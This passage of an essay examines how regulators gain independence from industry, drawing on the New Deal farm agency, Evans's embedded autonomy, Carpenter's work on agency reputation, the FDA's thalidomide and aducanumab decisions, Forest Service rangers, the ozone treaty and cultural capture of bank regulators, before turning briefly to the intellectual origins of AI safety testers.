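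The AAA could easily have ended up like the NRA. Roosevelt appointed George Peek to run it, even though Peek disagreed with its main policy. Peek wanted to fix prices and dump the surplus abroad, while his superior, Agriculture Secretary Henry A. Wallace, wanted production controls. Peek insisted on a separate division that he could fill with his own people, so there were two competing sections for wheat, two for cotton, and two for corn and hogs. His allies among the food processors opposed production cuts because they would have less food to process. Peek also tried to keep the processors' business records away from AAA officials who wanted to hold down prices for consumers.

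Wallace and Peek clashed repeatedly and took some of their disputes to Roosevelt. By the end of 1933 Peek had left. His successor, Chester Davis, supported production controls and merged the rival sections. From 1934 economists in Washington drew up most of the programmes, and local committees of farmers carried them out. A new planning division began to consider soil conservation and land use.

Because of this work, the planners had proposals ready when the Supreme Court struck down the farm act in January 1936. Within two months, Congress passed a law that paid farmers to conserve their soil, largely by planting less of the surplus crops. A second Agricultural Adjustment Act followed in 1938.

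Farm prices moved toward parity between 1933 and 1936, though the AAA doesn't deserve all the credit because the drought of 1934 also cut harvests. Skocpol and Finegold say observers doubt whether either agency did much for national recovery. They consider the AAA an administrative success because it chose a policy, carried it out and survived.

### Whom the farm experts overrode

The AAA at least partly overrode the food processors, who disliked the production cuts and kept fighting the agency after Peek had left. In 1935 The New Republic's *The Good Giant and the A.A.A* reported that the meatpacker Swift and Company, the butter manufacturers' association and the US Chamber of Commerce were trying to block amendments that would make the AAA more effective. Congress still amended the act that August, although the bill's supporters had already softened it. The tax on processors ended with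 the original act in 1936, but the payments to farmers continued.

It's much harder to say that the AAA overrode farmers. Roosevelt's advisers had to coax the main farm organisations into accepting production controls, and one of them, the Farmers' Union, never did. But Rasmussen, in a history of the farm laws, describes a 1933 conference of fifty farm leaders that proposed broad emergency powers for the executive. Wallace had called the conference to get such an agreement, so the idea may have been his, but the farm leaders did agree to it.

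The AAA's experts were not insulated from farmers in Trimberger's sense. Some had farmed, and farm associations were active in the colleges and agencies where they made their careers. The experts had fewer ties to processors. This fits Trimberger's argument that officials are reluctant to hurt groups they have ties to, but the case can't show how officials with no ties to anyone would act. The comparison with the NRA mainly shows that records, field staff and a shared plan let officials do things that a hastily assembled agency can't.

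The economists also needed the support of elected politicians. Wilson had his plan for years before Roosevelt's victory gave him a chance to use it, and the production-control camp beat Peek because Wallace and Roosevelt backed it. If Roosevelt had agreed with Peek, the crop statistics would have served a different policy.

### Other reasons the farm programme survived

Farming may have been easier to manage than industry. Crops follow a yearly cycle, so officials had fewer decisions to make than they would have had in a steel mill. Skocpol and Finegold reply that officials had to deal with millions of farms, whereas a few large firms dominated many industries. That is a fair answer, but it leaves out the AAA's payments to farmers who cooperated. Johnson had no such payment to offer a cotton mill.

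Cuellar, Levi and Weingast (2020) argue in *America as a Developing Country* that the Roosevelt administration paid too little attention to procedural limits when it designed the industrial recovery act, which helps explain why the NRA lost in court. But the AAA also lost in court, and Congress replaced it almost at once, so the legal flaws can't explain why only the farm programme came back.

Electoral politics explains more of this. Breimyer (1983), a former Department of Agriculture economist, stresses rural unrest and the many influential members of Congress who spoke for farmers in *Agricultural Philosophies and Policies in the New Deal*. Farming then made up 8.3% of the economy, against 2.5% in 1982. A senator from Iowa would have known without an economist's help that his voters wanted the cheques to continue, though he may have needed an economist to write a new law in a few weeks.

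A reviewer for the Independent Institute, an American free-market think tank, raises a different objection to Skocpol and Finegold's later book on the subject, arguing that it treats farm policy as mainly production control. If the AAA was mostly a way of sending money to farmers, its survival is weaker evidence of successful planning, because people rarely oppose subsidies they receive.

### The Farm Bureau takes over

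The local committees that ran the farm programme helped the American Farm Bureau Federation, an association of mainly commercial farmers, expand, which the economists had not planned. In many counties the extension agent who organised the committee already worked closely with the local farm bureau. A farmer who wanted to understand his contract had good reason to deal with the bureau, and a bureau with more members had more influence with his congressman.

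After 1936 the Farm Bureau had more influence over federal farm policy than anyone else, and used it to restrict the planners. It opposed anything that would shift money or power from established farmers to poorer ones. Economists in Washington had started a programme that made the Farm Bureau strong enough to stop them, which is why Skocpol concludes that state autonomy can come and go.

The limits had started to show earlier, in the cotton South. The AAA's contracts required plantation owners to share their payments with their tenants, but most did not, according to Spartacus Educational's *Southern Tenant Farmers Union*. Early in 1935 some of the AAA's lawyers tried to interpret the contracts to protect tenants from eviction, and Davis dismissed them with Wallace's approval. The lawyers had the same employer and worked under the same law as the economists who had beaten Peek, but they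 were challenging landowners whose cooperation the programme needed, and the head of the agency opposed them.

*Democratic Planning in Agricultural Policy* (Gilbert 1996) describes a more ambitious programme. The department set it up so that ordinary farmers and experts would discuss farm policy county by county, and elites and national lobbies would no longer dominate that policy. The Farm Bureau and Congress had destroyed the programme by the middle of 1942.

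The economists had no more success after the war. Between 1947 and 1949, according to Waters's thesis on farm legislation, agricultural economists urged Congress to abandon the existing programme because it would cause serious economic harm without solving farmers' problems, but Congress declined. Agricultural economists had shaped farm policy in 1933, when farm groups were divided and the president was looking for a plan. By 1947 farm groups had a programme to defend, and expert advice counted for much less.

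### The case for business as the author of the farm plan

G. William Domhoff, an American sociologist, has argued against Skocpol for decades. He thinks her account of the AAA starts too late, because business had already done much to produce the plan before Wilson took over the wheat section. In *Class and Power in the New Deal* (2011), Domhoff and Webber argue that moderate Northern business leaders representing some of the country's largest fortunes and companies proposed the farm act. In *The Corporate Rich and the Power Elite in the Twentieth Century*, Domhoff explains that such people usually influence policy by financing foundations and think tanks, whose experts work out proposals long before a crisis leads politicians to look for them.

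Some of the plan's history fits this well. Rockefeller money had paid for Wilson's experimental farms in Montana in the 1920s. In April 1932 a conference in Chicago appointed Wilson to chair a committee that would turn the plan he favoured into a bill. Wallace was a member, but so were Henry Harriman, who became president of the US Chamber of Commerce that year, and R. R. Rogers of the Prudential insurance company. Insurers held many farm mortgages that farmers couldn't repay at 1932 prices, so Prudential had its own reasons to want higher wheat prices.

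If Domhoff is right, the AAA's experts were carrying out a policy that one part of business wanted and another part, the food processors, opposed. The officials would still have been competent, but they would not have set the policy's goal.

Paying for research or joining a committee is weak evidence that someone decided what the experts concluded. The economist John D. Black presented a version of the plan to congressional committees in the spring of 1929, three years before Harriman and Rogers joined Wilson's committee. Wilson toured the country promoting the idea to farmers and business groups, so Harriman may have backed the plan because Wilson persuaded him.

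Looking more broadly at the social legislation of the early twentieth century, Domhoff finds in *The Death of State Autonomy Theory* that bills passed when large employers supported them or did not care, and failed when employers opposed them. Compensation for industrial accidents passed with employers' support, while health insurance, unemployment insurance and old-age pensions failed against their opposition. Forty-one states limited women's working hours, which cost employers little, but only fifteen passed minimum wages for women, which would have cost them more. Domhoff cites a statistical study by the sociologist Holly McCammon, which found that employers' resistance seemed to be an important reason why minimum-wage laws failed.

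This is good evidence that American business could block laws, and it offers another explanation for the end of the NRA. By 1935 many business leaders did not want the agency back, while farmers wanted their programme restored. Skocpol and Finegold can accept this explanation, but it leaves open why industrialists had turned against an agency built to their own design. They argue convincingly that the government lacked the staff and knowledge to make the agency work.

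Domhoff's rule is less useful for the AAA, because business was on both sides. It doesn't predict the result when Prudential wants higher crop prices and a meatpacker doesn't. The Wagner Act is a harder case for him, since it became law despite strong opposition from industrialists. Domhoff and Webber trace that law's origins to business moderates too, but employers still lost the final fight over it.

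### Skocpol's change of mind

Other scholars came to doubt that "state" and "society" were separate enough to compete as explanations. The sociologists Jess Gilbert and Carolyn Howe made this argument about New Deal farming in *Beyond "State vs. Society"* (1991). They argued that conflicts among agrarian classes had helped to create the Department of Agriculture's capacity. On this view, the colleges and the Extension Service were strong partly because commercial farmers had wanted them, so it makes little sense to call their graduates independent of farmers. *Racial Orders, Congress, and the Agricultural Welfare State, 1865–1940* adds that the racial order and party alignments shaped farm policy in Congress.

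Skocpol herself moved partly in this direction. In *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers* (1992) she called her approach "polity-centered", meaning that parties, social movements and coalitions of pressure groups deserve attention along with officials. She had been studying the women's organisations of the early twentieth century, which won laws in dozens of states before most American women could vote. The independence of officials could not easily explain that success.

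Domhoff overstated the change when he took it as a surrender and declared state autonomy theory dead for the United States. Three years later, in their 1995 book on the New Deal, Finegold and Skocpol still explained the fates of the AAA and the NRA by the government's capacity to run them. Skocpol gave up the idea that officials come first in explaining American policy, but she still held that their knowledge and organisation affect what a government can do.

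### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Archival records could help show who shaped the farm plan. The National Agricultural Library holds letters that Wilson wrote while travelling to promote the plan, addressed to Mordecai Ezekiel, an economist who also worked on farm policy. If the letters or early drafts show that Harriman and Rogers changed the plan to suit lenders, or that Wilson dropped things he wanted to keep their support, Domhoff's reading becomes much stronger. If the bill that left the committee in 1932 was substantially the same as the economists' original plan, it seems more likely that the economists persuaded their backers to support it.

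Knowing what else the foundations funded would also help. If they supported economists on all sides of the farm debate, their money explains why there were so many experts but not why production control won. But if they funded this plan and refused to fund its rivals, they were choosing a policy.

The most telling evidence would be disagreements between the experts and the businesses that had sponsored them. The president of the Chamber of Commerce helped draft the plan in 1932, but by 1935 the Chamber was fighting a bill to strengthen the AAA. Congress strengthened it anyway, which counts against the idea that the agency depended on its early business backers. But a single defeat for the Chamber is weak evidence, especially since the bill's supporters had already softened it and the farmers who wanted it had far more votes than the economists who wrote it.

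## Independence through outside ties and reputation

The New Deal's farm agency and the NRA both had close ties to the people whose output they tried to control, so ties alone can't explain why only one of them worked. Some scholars argue that officials need outside ties to have any power at all, which is hard to reconcile with Trimberger's two tests.

### Embedded autonomy

In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), the sociologist Peter Evans asked why some governments helped their countries industrialise while others held them back. He followed the computer industries of Brazil, India and South Korea through the 1970s and 1980s and interviewed dozens of current and former officials. He concluded that the governments that did best had "embedded autonomy", a coherent career bureaucracy with dense working ties to industry.

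The first half of this idea comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. A Weberian agency recruits on merit and offers predictable promotions to officials who stay, so they have a career to lose if they take bribes. Weber also wanted these officials to stand apart from society, but Evans disagrees.

Suppose a ministry wants local firms to make computers and is considering a five-year ban on foreign machines. It needs to know whether any local firm can build a working terminal, and whether the firm's owner would invest if the ban came. Officials who never meet manufacturers will have to guess. Even if they guess right, they can't carry out the plan themselves, because private firms have to build the factories. Evans therefore expects isolated officials to be ignorant and ineffective.

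Suppose the officials know every manufacturer in the country but owe their jobs to patrons and feel no loyalty to the ministry. One wants to ban imported keyboards because his friend makes them, while another wants cheap imports because her cousin assembles computers. All the manufacturers might gain from a shared research laboratory, but each would like the others to pay for it. A ministry divided among their friends can't make them contribute and ends up handing out favours instead.

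Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, is the extreme case. Evans calls its government predatory because it took what it could from society and gave back nothing of value. Zaire's officials had many outside ties, but these were personal ties that they used for their own gain. South Korea came closest to embedded autonomy. Its government first sheltered local firms from foreign competition, then pushed and helped them to take on harder kinds of production. By the late 1980s, Korea's large business groups were competing with the world's leading makers of memory chips.

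Korea's ties to business had an unusual history, however. In *Weekly Reading Interrogations #1* (Peck, Wright and Slez, 2005), a set of written comments for a university seminar, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright points out that Korea seemed to be heading towards a politics of favours in the 1950s and early 1960s. The military then intervened and attacked leading corrupt officials and economic elites. On this account, the government showed that it could hurt business before it began working closely with firms. This is much closer to Trimberger's view than the phrase "dense ties to industry" suggests.

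In the same comments, the geographer Jamie Peck makes the more basic complaint that Evans knows which countries succeeded and reads their officials' actions in that light, so his evidence that the officials caused the success is mostly circumstantial. Peck suspects that the book would have read differently ten years later, after the Asian financial crisis and India's boom in outsourcing. The theory also risks being circular, because it can't be proved wrong if close ties count as embeddedness when a country grows and as favouritism when it doesn't. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure the bureaucracy's coherence separately from its results.

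The biggest difficulty in applying Evans to regulators is that his officials and his firms mostly wanted the same thing. The Korean government wanted Korean firms to make more computers, and so did the firms. The clearest losers were foreign computer makers, and local manufacturers were happy to see them shut out. Evans also discusses officials who mainly police firms, whom he calls "custodians", but he expected them to do less for growth than officials who promote new industries. He found that Brazil and India used up scarce capacity on restrictive rules and state-owned computer firms. This is a reasonable finding about how to build an industry, but it is little help in working out how to stop one from selling a dangerous product.

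Evans also found that successfully promoting local firms can weaken the officials who do it. The firms had needed protection while they were small. At the end of the 1980s, the stronger ones formed alliances with foreign companies, as in IBM's joint venture in India. These alliances gave them technology and access to world markets that their own governments couldn't match, so they had less reason to listen to officials.

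The Korean arrangement left workers out, too. Evans looked at Austria and the Indian state of Kerala for signs that officials could build ties with labour as well as capital, and thought broader ties might last longer. He later thought the whole discussion should cover wider social groups, according to *The evolution of thinking about the State in Peter Evans's view*.

### Merit careers and economic growth in 35 countries

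*Bureaucracy and Growth* (Evans and Rauch, 1999) provides a separate measure of coherence. It covers 35 developing countries between 1970 and 1990, from South Korea and Singapore, where income per person grew by more than 6% a year, to Zaire, where it shrank by more than 2% a year. Evans and Rauch surveyed 126 experts between 1993 and 1996, with at least three for nearly every country.

Each expert named the agencies with the most power over economic policy, then reported what share of their senior officials had entered through a formal examination, how long they usually stayed, and how high they could expect to rise. The experts also compared the officials' pay with that of private managers and said whether graduates of the best universities wanted these jobs. Evans and Rauch averaged the answers for each country and combined ten items into a "Weberianness Scale."

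Scores on the scale had a correlation of 0.67 with growth in income per person over the twenty years, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. They had almost no correlation (0.05) with a country's initial income, so the scores don't seem to reflect richer countries being able to afford better civil services. The relationship with growth also held after Evans and Rauch controlled for income and average years of schooling in 1965. With those controls, each extra point on the scale went with about 16 percentage points more total growth over the period. An increase of one standard deviation in the score went with about 0.6 standard deviations more growth, which is a large association for this kind of study.

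The association between Weberian bureaucracy and growth is less secure than it looks from these figures. The four East Asian "tigers" (Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan) had both the most Weberian bureaucracies and the fastest growth, while African countries were at the bottom on both. The association remained statistically significant when Evans and Rauch controlled for East Asia alone, but not when they also controlled for Africa or Latin America. With only 35 countries, it is hard to separate the effect of merit careers from that of whatever else the tigers had in common.

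The experts also knew which countries had boomed. Evans and Rauch criticised commercial ratings of governments for the same problem, since a consultant may give a country's bureaucracy good marks because its economy is growing fast. They tried to avoid this by asking the experts for facts instead of judgements of quality. That should help, but an expert who isn't sure how many Korean officials sat an examination may still guess high.

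The study has two more limits as evidence about regulators. First, it didn't measure officials' working contacts with business, so it tests the "autonomy" in embedded autonomy but not the "embedded" part. The closest item covered how often senior officials spent large parts of their careers in private firms, and the study scored staying in government as more Weberian. Second, the outcome it measured is growth, which an agency can help by giving firms what they want or by building good roads. A country's score therefore doesn't show whether its drug inspectors ever ruled against a company.

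### Reputation among many groups

In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, Daniel Carpenter (2001) studied officials who said no to some of the most powerful people in the United States. He compared three federal departments between 1860 and 1930, using more than fifty thousand pages of documents and data on more than seven thousand civil servants. He counts officials as autonomous when they do what they want and politicians and organised interests defer to them despite preferring something else. This is closer to an override than to autonomy in Skocpol's sense, because others have to give way.

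Carpenter doubts that separating an agency from politics and patronage is enough to make it independent. Congress introduced merit hiring in 1883, but interest groups could still influence whom the president appointed to run an agency, and courts and legislators could still restrict what the agency did. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, was in principle free from party control. In 1920 Congress told it to draw up a national plan for railway mergers. The commission took nine years to adopt one, and in three of those years it asked Congress to take the job away.

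Politicians believed the successful agencies could do something nobody else could, so they had no easy alternative to the agencies' plans. That reputation also had to be shared by groups with little else in common. An agency valued by only one group has to keep that group happy, but one valued by farmers, doctors, merchants and women's clubs can disappoint any one of them and still have the others' support. A congressman who attacks it will also annoy several kinds of voter.

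Officials in the middle of a department, such as bureau chiefs, are well placed to build such a reputation. They often stay for decades and know the work. They can start a small experiment, show that it works and make friends outside the government before they ask for more power.

In 1905, Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester in the Department of Agriculture, used outside support to get Congress to move the national forest reserves from the Department of the Interior to his own department. Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House, opposed the move. Pinchot's supporters included the Sierra Club, the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the National Board of Trade and associations of western ranchers. After the transfer, Pinchot charged fees for logging, mining and grazing that the law had never mentioned, and some of the ranchers who had backed him had to pay them.

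The Post Office's savings banks are a better test, because the opponents were an organised industry. Postal officials wanted to let people deposit savings at post offices, and bankers did not want to compete with the government. In the early 1890s Congress had balked at the department's ideas for new services, citing its large deficit, which officials then reduced. The Panic of 1907, a banking crisis, gave savers a good reason to worry about private banks, which many European immigrants already distrusted. The department presented postal savings as a way to encourage thrift among the poor, and won over welfare reformers, journalists and farm organisations. Congress passed the Postal Savings Act in 1910.

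According to Carpenter, this coalition defeated the bankers' associations when they tried to limit the department's discretion. The act limited the bankers' losses by capping an account at $500, paying savers only 2% interest and sending most of the deposits to local banks. But the bankers had to accept a government savings bank in nearly every post office that sold money orders, so it was still an override, though a softened one.

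Carpenter calls the Department of the Interior perhaps the feeblest agency in American government before the New Deal, though it should have done better than the Post Office. It controlled vast areas of public land and paid billions of dollars in pensions to Civil War veterans, so it had beneficiaries in every state and class. But on pensions it followed the wishes of Republicans in Congress and the Grand Army of the Republic, the Union veterans' association. Congress ignored the department's proposal to centralise the pension system. In 1902 the department received more than $100 million to irrigate dry land in the West, and within about a decade it had wasted so much of the money that Congress put all its projects under outside review.

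Interior had the money and the legal authority, so its failure is good evidence that neither is enough. The comparison is weaker evidence that reputation made the difference. It is easy to credit an agency with a good reputation after it has won, so Carpenter needs signs of that reputation from before the victory, and he has some. The Post Office cut its deficit well before 1910, and Pinchot's allies had lined up before the vote. But a banking panic also helped the Post Office, which fits Skocpol's view that officials get their chance in a crisis.

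The postal department shows that an agency can earn deference without scientists or a good cause. Its officials had few scientific or professional credentials. The department was behind the Comstock law of 1873 against obscene material, and with the support of moral reformers it became the most feared moral police the country had known. Postal officials used their independence to censor the mail, and they were independent enough of the president to refuse when Theodore Roosevelt tried to turn that power on his political opponents.

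### Thalidomide and the drug regulator

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began with a coalition like Pinchot's. Harvey Wiley, chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, campaigned for twenty years for a national law on impure food and medicines. By 1906 more than a hundred organisations supported him, including the American Medical Association, and his bureau largely wrote the act that Congress passed that year. Supporters then fought off attempts to narrow the bureau's work.

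A stronger law followed in 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people. Companies now had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it. But if the agency raised no objection within a set period, normally sixty days, the company could sell the drug, so a drug could reach the market because its reviewer was slow or timid.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. She thought the evidence of safety was poor and declared the application incomplete several times. Each time, Merrell had to submit more data and the sixty-day review period started again. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal that linked the drug to nerve damage.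 She asked Merrell about it, then asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Merrell complained to her superiors, who backed her.

In November 1961 a German doctor linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and the manufacturer withdrew it in Germany. Merrell gave up its application to sell the drug in the United States the following March. Worldwide, the drug harmed more than ten thousand babies. Few of them were in the United States, but some cases occurred there because the law had let Merrell give tablets to more than a thousand doctors as an "investigational" drug.

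Kelsey's refusal meets the definition of an override, since Merrell objected throughout and the refusal held. When she first sent the application back, she had seen that the company couldn't support its claims, but she hadn't foreseen the birth defects. A rule let her delay approval because the claims were unsupported. The letter that raised her suspicions came from a doctor with no connection to Merrell. She would have had less to ask about if she had relied on what the company chose to tell her.

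The case also changed the law. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over high prices, and his bill was in trouble. In July 1962 the Washington Post told Kelsey's story, and in October President Kennedy signed a version of the bill without Kefauver's measures on patents and prices, which was a win for the industry. But companies now had to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked, in addition to proving that it was safe. They also had to wait for the FDA's approval, and could no longer sell a drug just because the agency had not responded.

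This reversal does much to solve the problem that Evans thought required close ties. The mill owners of 1933 could withhold their figures and keep selling cloth, but a drug company that withholds its figures can't sell its drug. The FDA doesn't need close ties with the company to learn about the drug, although it does need staff who can tell a good trial from a bad one.

The agency soon used its new powers on drugs already on sale. Panels of outside scientists reviewed thousands of them, and one panel judged that Upjohn's profitable antibiotic Panalba was not effective as a fixed combination of drugs. Upjohn sued to keep it on the market and lost in 1970. Independence also had a drawback. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and cost patients more than it saved them. Others replied that the number had begun to fall before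 1962. Either way, regulators who remember nearly approving a harmful drug have a reason to be too slow, and patients who die waiting for a drug are less visible than patients harmed by one.

### Aducanumab

The FDA's position had changed by 2021. Companies have paid fees for the review of their drugs since 1992, and these fees now cover more than half the cost of that work. Patient groups were once mostly the agency's allies against unsafe medicines, but beginning with AIDS activists in the 1980s, they had often pressed it to approve drugs faster.

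Biogen developed aducanumab to treat Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 it stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. The complete data from one trial later suggested that a high dose slightly slowed patients' decline, while the other trial showed no benefit. Biogen and FDA staff worked through these results together and presented them to the agency's outside advisers in a joint document. An FDA statistician and the advisers disagreed with the favourable reading. When asked whether the trial with the better result could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, ten advisers said no, one was uncertain and none said yes.

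The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 anyway. It used a faster procedure, reasoning that aducanumab removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and that this was reasonably likely to help them. Three advisers resigned. A congressional investigation later criticised the agency's unusually close collaboration with Biogen.

This was not clearly capture. Some of the agency's experts seem to have believed in the drug, and patients' families badly wanted it. A similar drug, lecanemab, later slowed decline modestly in a large trial, so the bet on amyloid had some basis. But the agency had built its reputation on demanding proof that drugs work, and here it accepted much less from a company it had helped to make its case.

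What followed fits Carpenter's theory quite well. Several leading hospitals refused to give the drug. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited payment mostly to patients in clinical trials, although it normally covers what the FDA approves. Biogen abandoned aducanumab in 2024. The FDA had kept all its legal powers, but other institutions no longer trusted its judgment. The case raises a problem for Carpenter's idea that varied supporters protect an agency, because an agency can have many supporters who mostly want the same decision. Here the patient groups wanted the same decision as the company, and the Alzheimer's Association, which campaigned for approval, had received money from Biogen.

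### Which ties help and which harm

Ties help officials when they bring in information that the regulated firm doesn't control, as the letter about nerve damage did for Kelsey. Contact with the firm also helps if officials can check what they hear and act without the firm's consent. Korean officials talked to manufacturers constantly, but the manufacturers needed the officials' protection. Support from groups that want different things also helps, because officials can lose one group's backing and carry on.

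Ties are harmful when officials can't do without them. Interior could not defy the veterans' association, and the farm planners found they could not defy the Farm Bureau. Money from the regulated industry creates some of the same dependence, and an official's hope of a job there may too. Working with a company on the evidence does harm even when nobody gains personally, because staff who have spent a year helping the company make its case are badly placed to judge that case.

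When an agency forms close ties to industry also seems to matter. Korea's rulers confronted business before they worked closely with it, and the FDA gained the power to block drugs more than fifty years before it began to rely on companies' fees. Neither case shows that an agency can start with close ties to an industry and become willing to oppose it later.

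## Shared technical beliefs among officials

An official who meets a company every week may still refuse its requests if she has firm ideas about what the company should have to prove. She is more likely to hold to them if her colleagues share them. A technical ideology is a set of beliefs about problems and proper methods that officials acquire through shared training and work. The New Deal's farm economists had one, as did the Peruvian officers who learned at military school that land reform was their job.

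### How shared beliefs could make officials independent

Suppose two engineers with the same expertise test the power-grid model at an AI institute and find the same fault. They also follow the same professional norms, since both report the result honestly and neither would accept a gift from the developer. But one thinks the developer must show that a model is safe before releasing it, while the other thinks the government must show that it is dangerous before delaying it. Their test result can't settle this disagreement. Beliefs of this kind make up a technical ideology, and engineers who trained together are likely to share them.

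Unlike a shared technical belief, party loyalty follows a leader. An engineer who objects to an AI system's release out of loyalty to the minister will stop objecting when the minister changes his mind, but one who learned in her training that developers must prove safety will still object after the next election. The two motives can be hard to tell apart in practice, because parties attract people who already have views about regulation.

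If all forty engineers think the developer must prove its system is safe, they will reach similar conclusions without orders from the director. When the developer asks for an exception, they can point to a standard they apply to everyone. An engineer who gives way also has to face thirty-nine colleagues who would have refused. Praise or a job offer from the developer will tempt her less if she cares most about what her colleagues think.

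### The forest rangers

The American political scientist Herbert Kaufman described how the US Forest Service deliberately produced such beliefs. In the 1950s, its rangers each ran a district of public forest, often far from their superiors, and dealt constantly with loggers and other local people who wanted something from the land. For *The Forest Ranger* (1960), Kaufman studied five rangers in different parts of the country. Talking About Organizations' *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector* explains that he wanted to know why they hadn't "gone native" by caring more about their neighbours' wishes than the service's.

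Forest Service rangers shared technical beliefs partly because of whom the service hired. Most had learned similar methods at forestry schools, and the service looked for people who would fit in. The rangers were also all men until 1979, when two women joined a group of more than 620, according to *Women Forest Rangers* (Carroll, Freemuth and Alm, 1996).

After hiring a ranger, the service gave him more training and a thick manual. It moved him to a new district every few years, so he never depended on one town for long and got to know foresters across the country. He also had to keep an official diary of his working day, which inspectors could compare with his reports and with the state of the forest.

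Suppose a rancher wants to graze 300 cattle on a meadow that the local forest ranger thinks can feed 200. The two are neighbours, and their children play together. But every forester the ranger respects would call this overgrazing. The ranger will move to another district in two years, and before then an inspector will walk across the meadow and read the ranger's diary. The ranger will probably say no without asking headquarters.

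Kaufman concluded that rangers mostly did what the Forest Service wanted because they had come to want it themselves. But he studied only five rangers, in an agency already famous for being well run. His account also can't separate the effect of shared beliefs from that of inspections and transfers, which would have restrained even a ranger who didn't hold those beliefs.

The rangers' training could also lead them to side with an industry. Many foresters thought clear-cutting, or felling all the trees in an area at once, was sound practice in some kinds of forest. Timber companies liked it because it was cheap, and they didn't need to bribe foresters who already believed in it. When hunters and hikers objected in the 1960s and early 1970s, the Forest Service defended the practice. A federal court ruled against clear-cutting in a West Virginia forest in 1973, and Congress rewrote the law in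 1976.

The service later hired more ecologists and wildlife biologists. According to the foreword to a history of the agency by Roth and Harmon, this weakened the foresters' hold on it. The newcomers made the service less united, but they also noticed things that foresters had learned to overlook.

### Epistemic communities and the ozone layer

Officials may hold the same beliefs as experts outside government. In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas wrote about "epistemic communities", networks of recognised experts who agree on what causes a problem, what counts as good evidence about it, why it matters and what governments should do. Politicians turn to these networks when they don't understand a problem. The experts have the most influence when some of them hold government posts.

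One of Haas's cases is the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, and the other producers replied that this was unproven. By the mid-1980s, the atmospheric scientists who took the warning seriously had allies at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the State Department and the UN's environment programme. They all believed that waiting for proof was dangerous, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades.

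In 1986, American producers said they could accept a limit on the growth of CFCs. The officials pressed for deep cuts despite opposition within the Reagan administration. In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

This went well beyond what the producers had offered, so officials at least partly overrode them. But DuPont had its own reasons not to fight to the end. It was well placed to make substitutes, which were more expensive and would sell only if governments restricted CFCs. This helps explain why the cuts met less resistance than they might have, but the officials' beliefs better explain why the United States asked for deep cuts before scientists had confirmed what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica.

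The Montreal Protocol was based on the belief that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) deplete the ozone layer. That belief came from university chemists, and acting on it meant restricting a profitable product. The result could have been very different if officials had learned their chemistry from DuPont, a major CFC manufacturer.

### Cultural capture before the financial crisis

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the legal scholar James Kwak argues that American bank regulators came to see problems much as the industry did, without bribes or job offers. He calls this cultural capture.

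His first example is a dispute over credit card late fees. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank for charging fees that she said broke her state's law. While the case was in the courts, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that defined late fees as interest. Under that definition, Citibank had to follow only the law of South Dakota, where it had based its card business because the rules there were favourable. Twenty-five states backed Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won.

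In 2003 the same regulator proposed to free national banks from more state laws. It received over 2,700 letters, and most that weren't form letters opposed the plan. It made some changes but kept the core. The regulator could resist pressure from states and consumer groups, and it used this ability to give banks what they wanted.

Kwak suggests that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they identify with, people of higher status and people in their social networks. For example, a regulator may meet a bank's lawyer who went to his law school, earns several times as much as he does and sends her children to the same school as his. He may find her argument more convincing than the same argument from a stranger, even though she hasn't offered him anything.

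Some of Kwak's evidence comes from experiments. In one, Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random. In another, researchers labelled some people "stars", supposedly for doing well on a trivia quiz but in fact more or less at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. These experiments make Kwak's mechanisms plausible, but neither involved a regulator making a decision about a bank.

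Bank regulators probably saw themselves in a way that favoured banks. Before 2010, no federal agency's main job was to protect customers from banks, so few people joined one for that purpose. That year, staff preparing a new consumer agency visited a large financial institution, where an executive introduced himself to a man he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the man replied, though he worked for the bank's main regulator, which kept a team on site. The Forest Service had moved its rangers around to prevent this kind of identification.

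Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with the EPA, whose staff often join because they want to protect the environment. They and their colleagues expect to disappoint polluters.

But regulators before 2008 may have favoured deregulation for other reasons. Economists had made a respectable case that freer markets would make credit cheaper, and an official could accept it without any contact with bankers. Kwak writes in a blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), that the hard part was distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology". In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he concedes that he still can't isolate its effect, because every decision has several possible causes and nobody collects data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

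Researchers could better judge why examiners become lenient by comparing those with the same training but different amounts of contact with banks. If examiners who spent years inside one bank became more lenient than those who moved between banks, contact would be the more likely cause. If both groups were equally lenient, the cause would more likely be what they had learned before becoming examiners.

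### Where AI testers learned to think about risk

Many AI testers began worrying about the technology before governments employed anyone to test it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a machine more capable than people could be an existential risk, meaning it could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety research to these arguments and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good.

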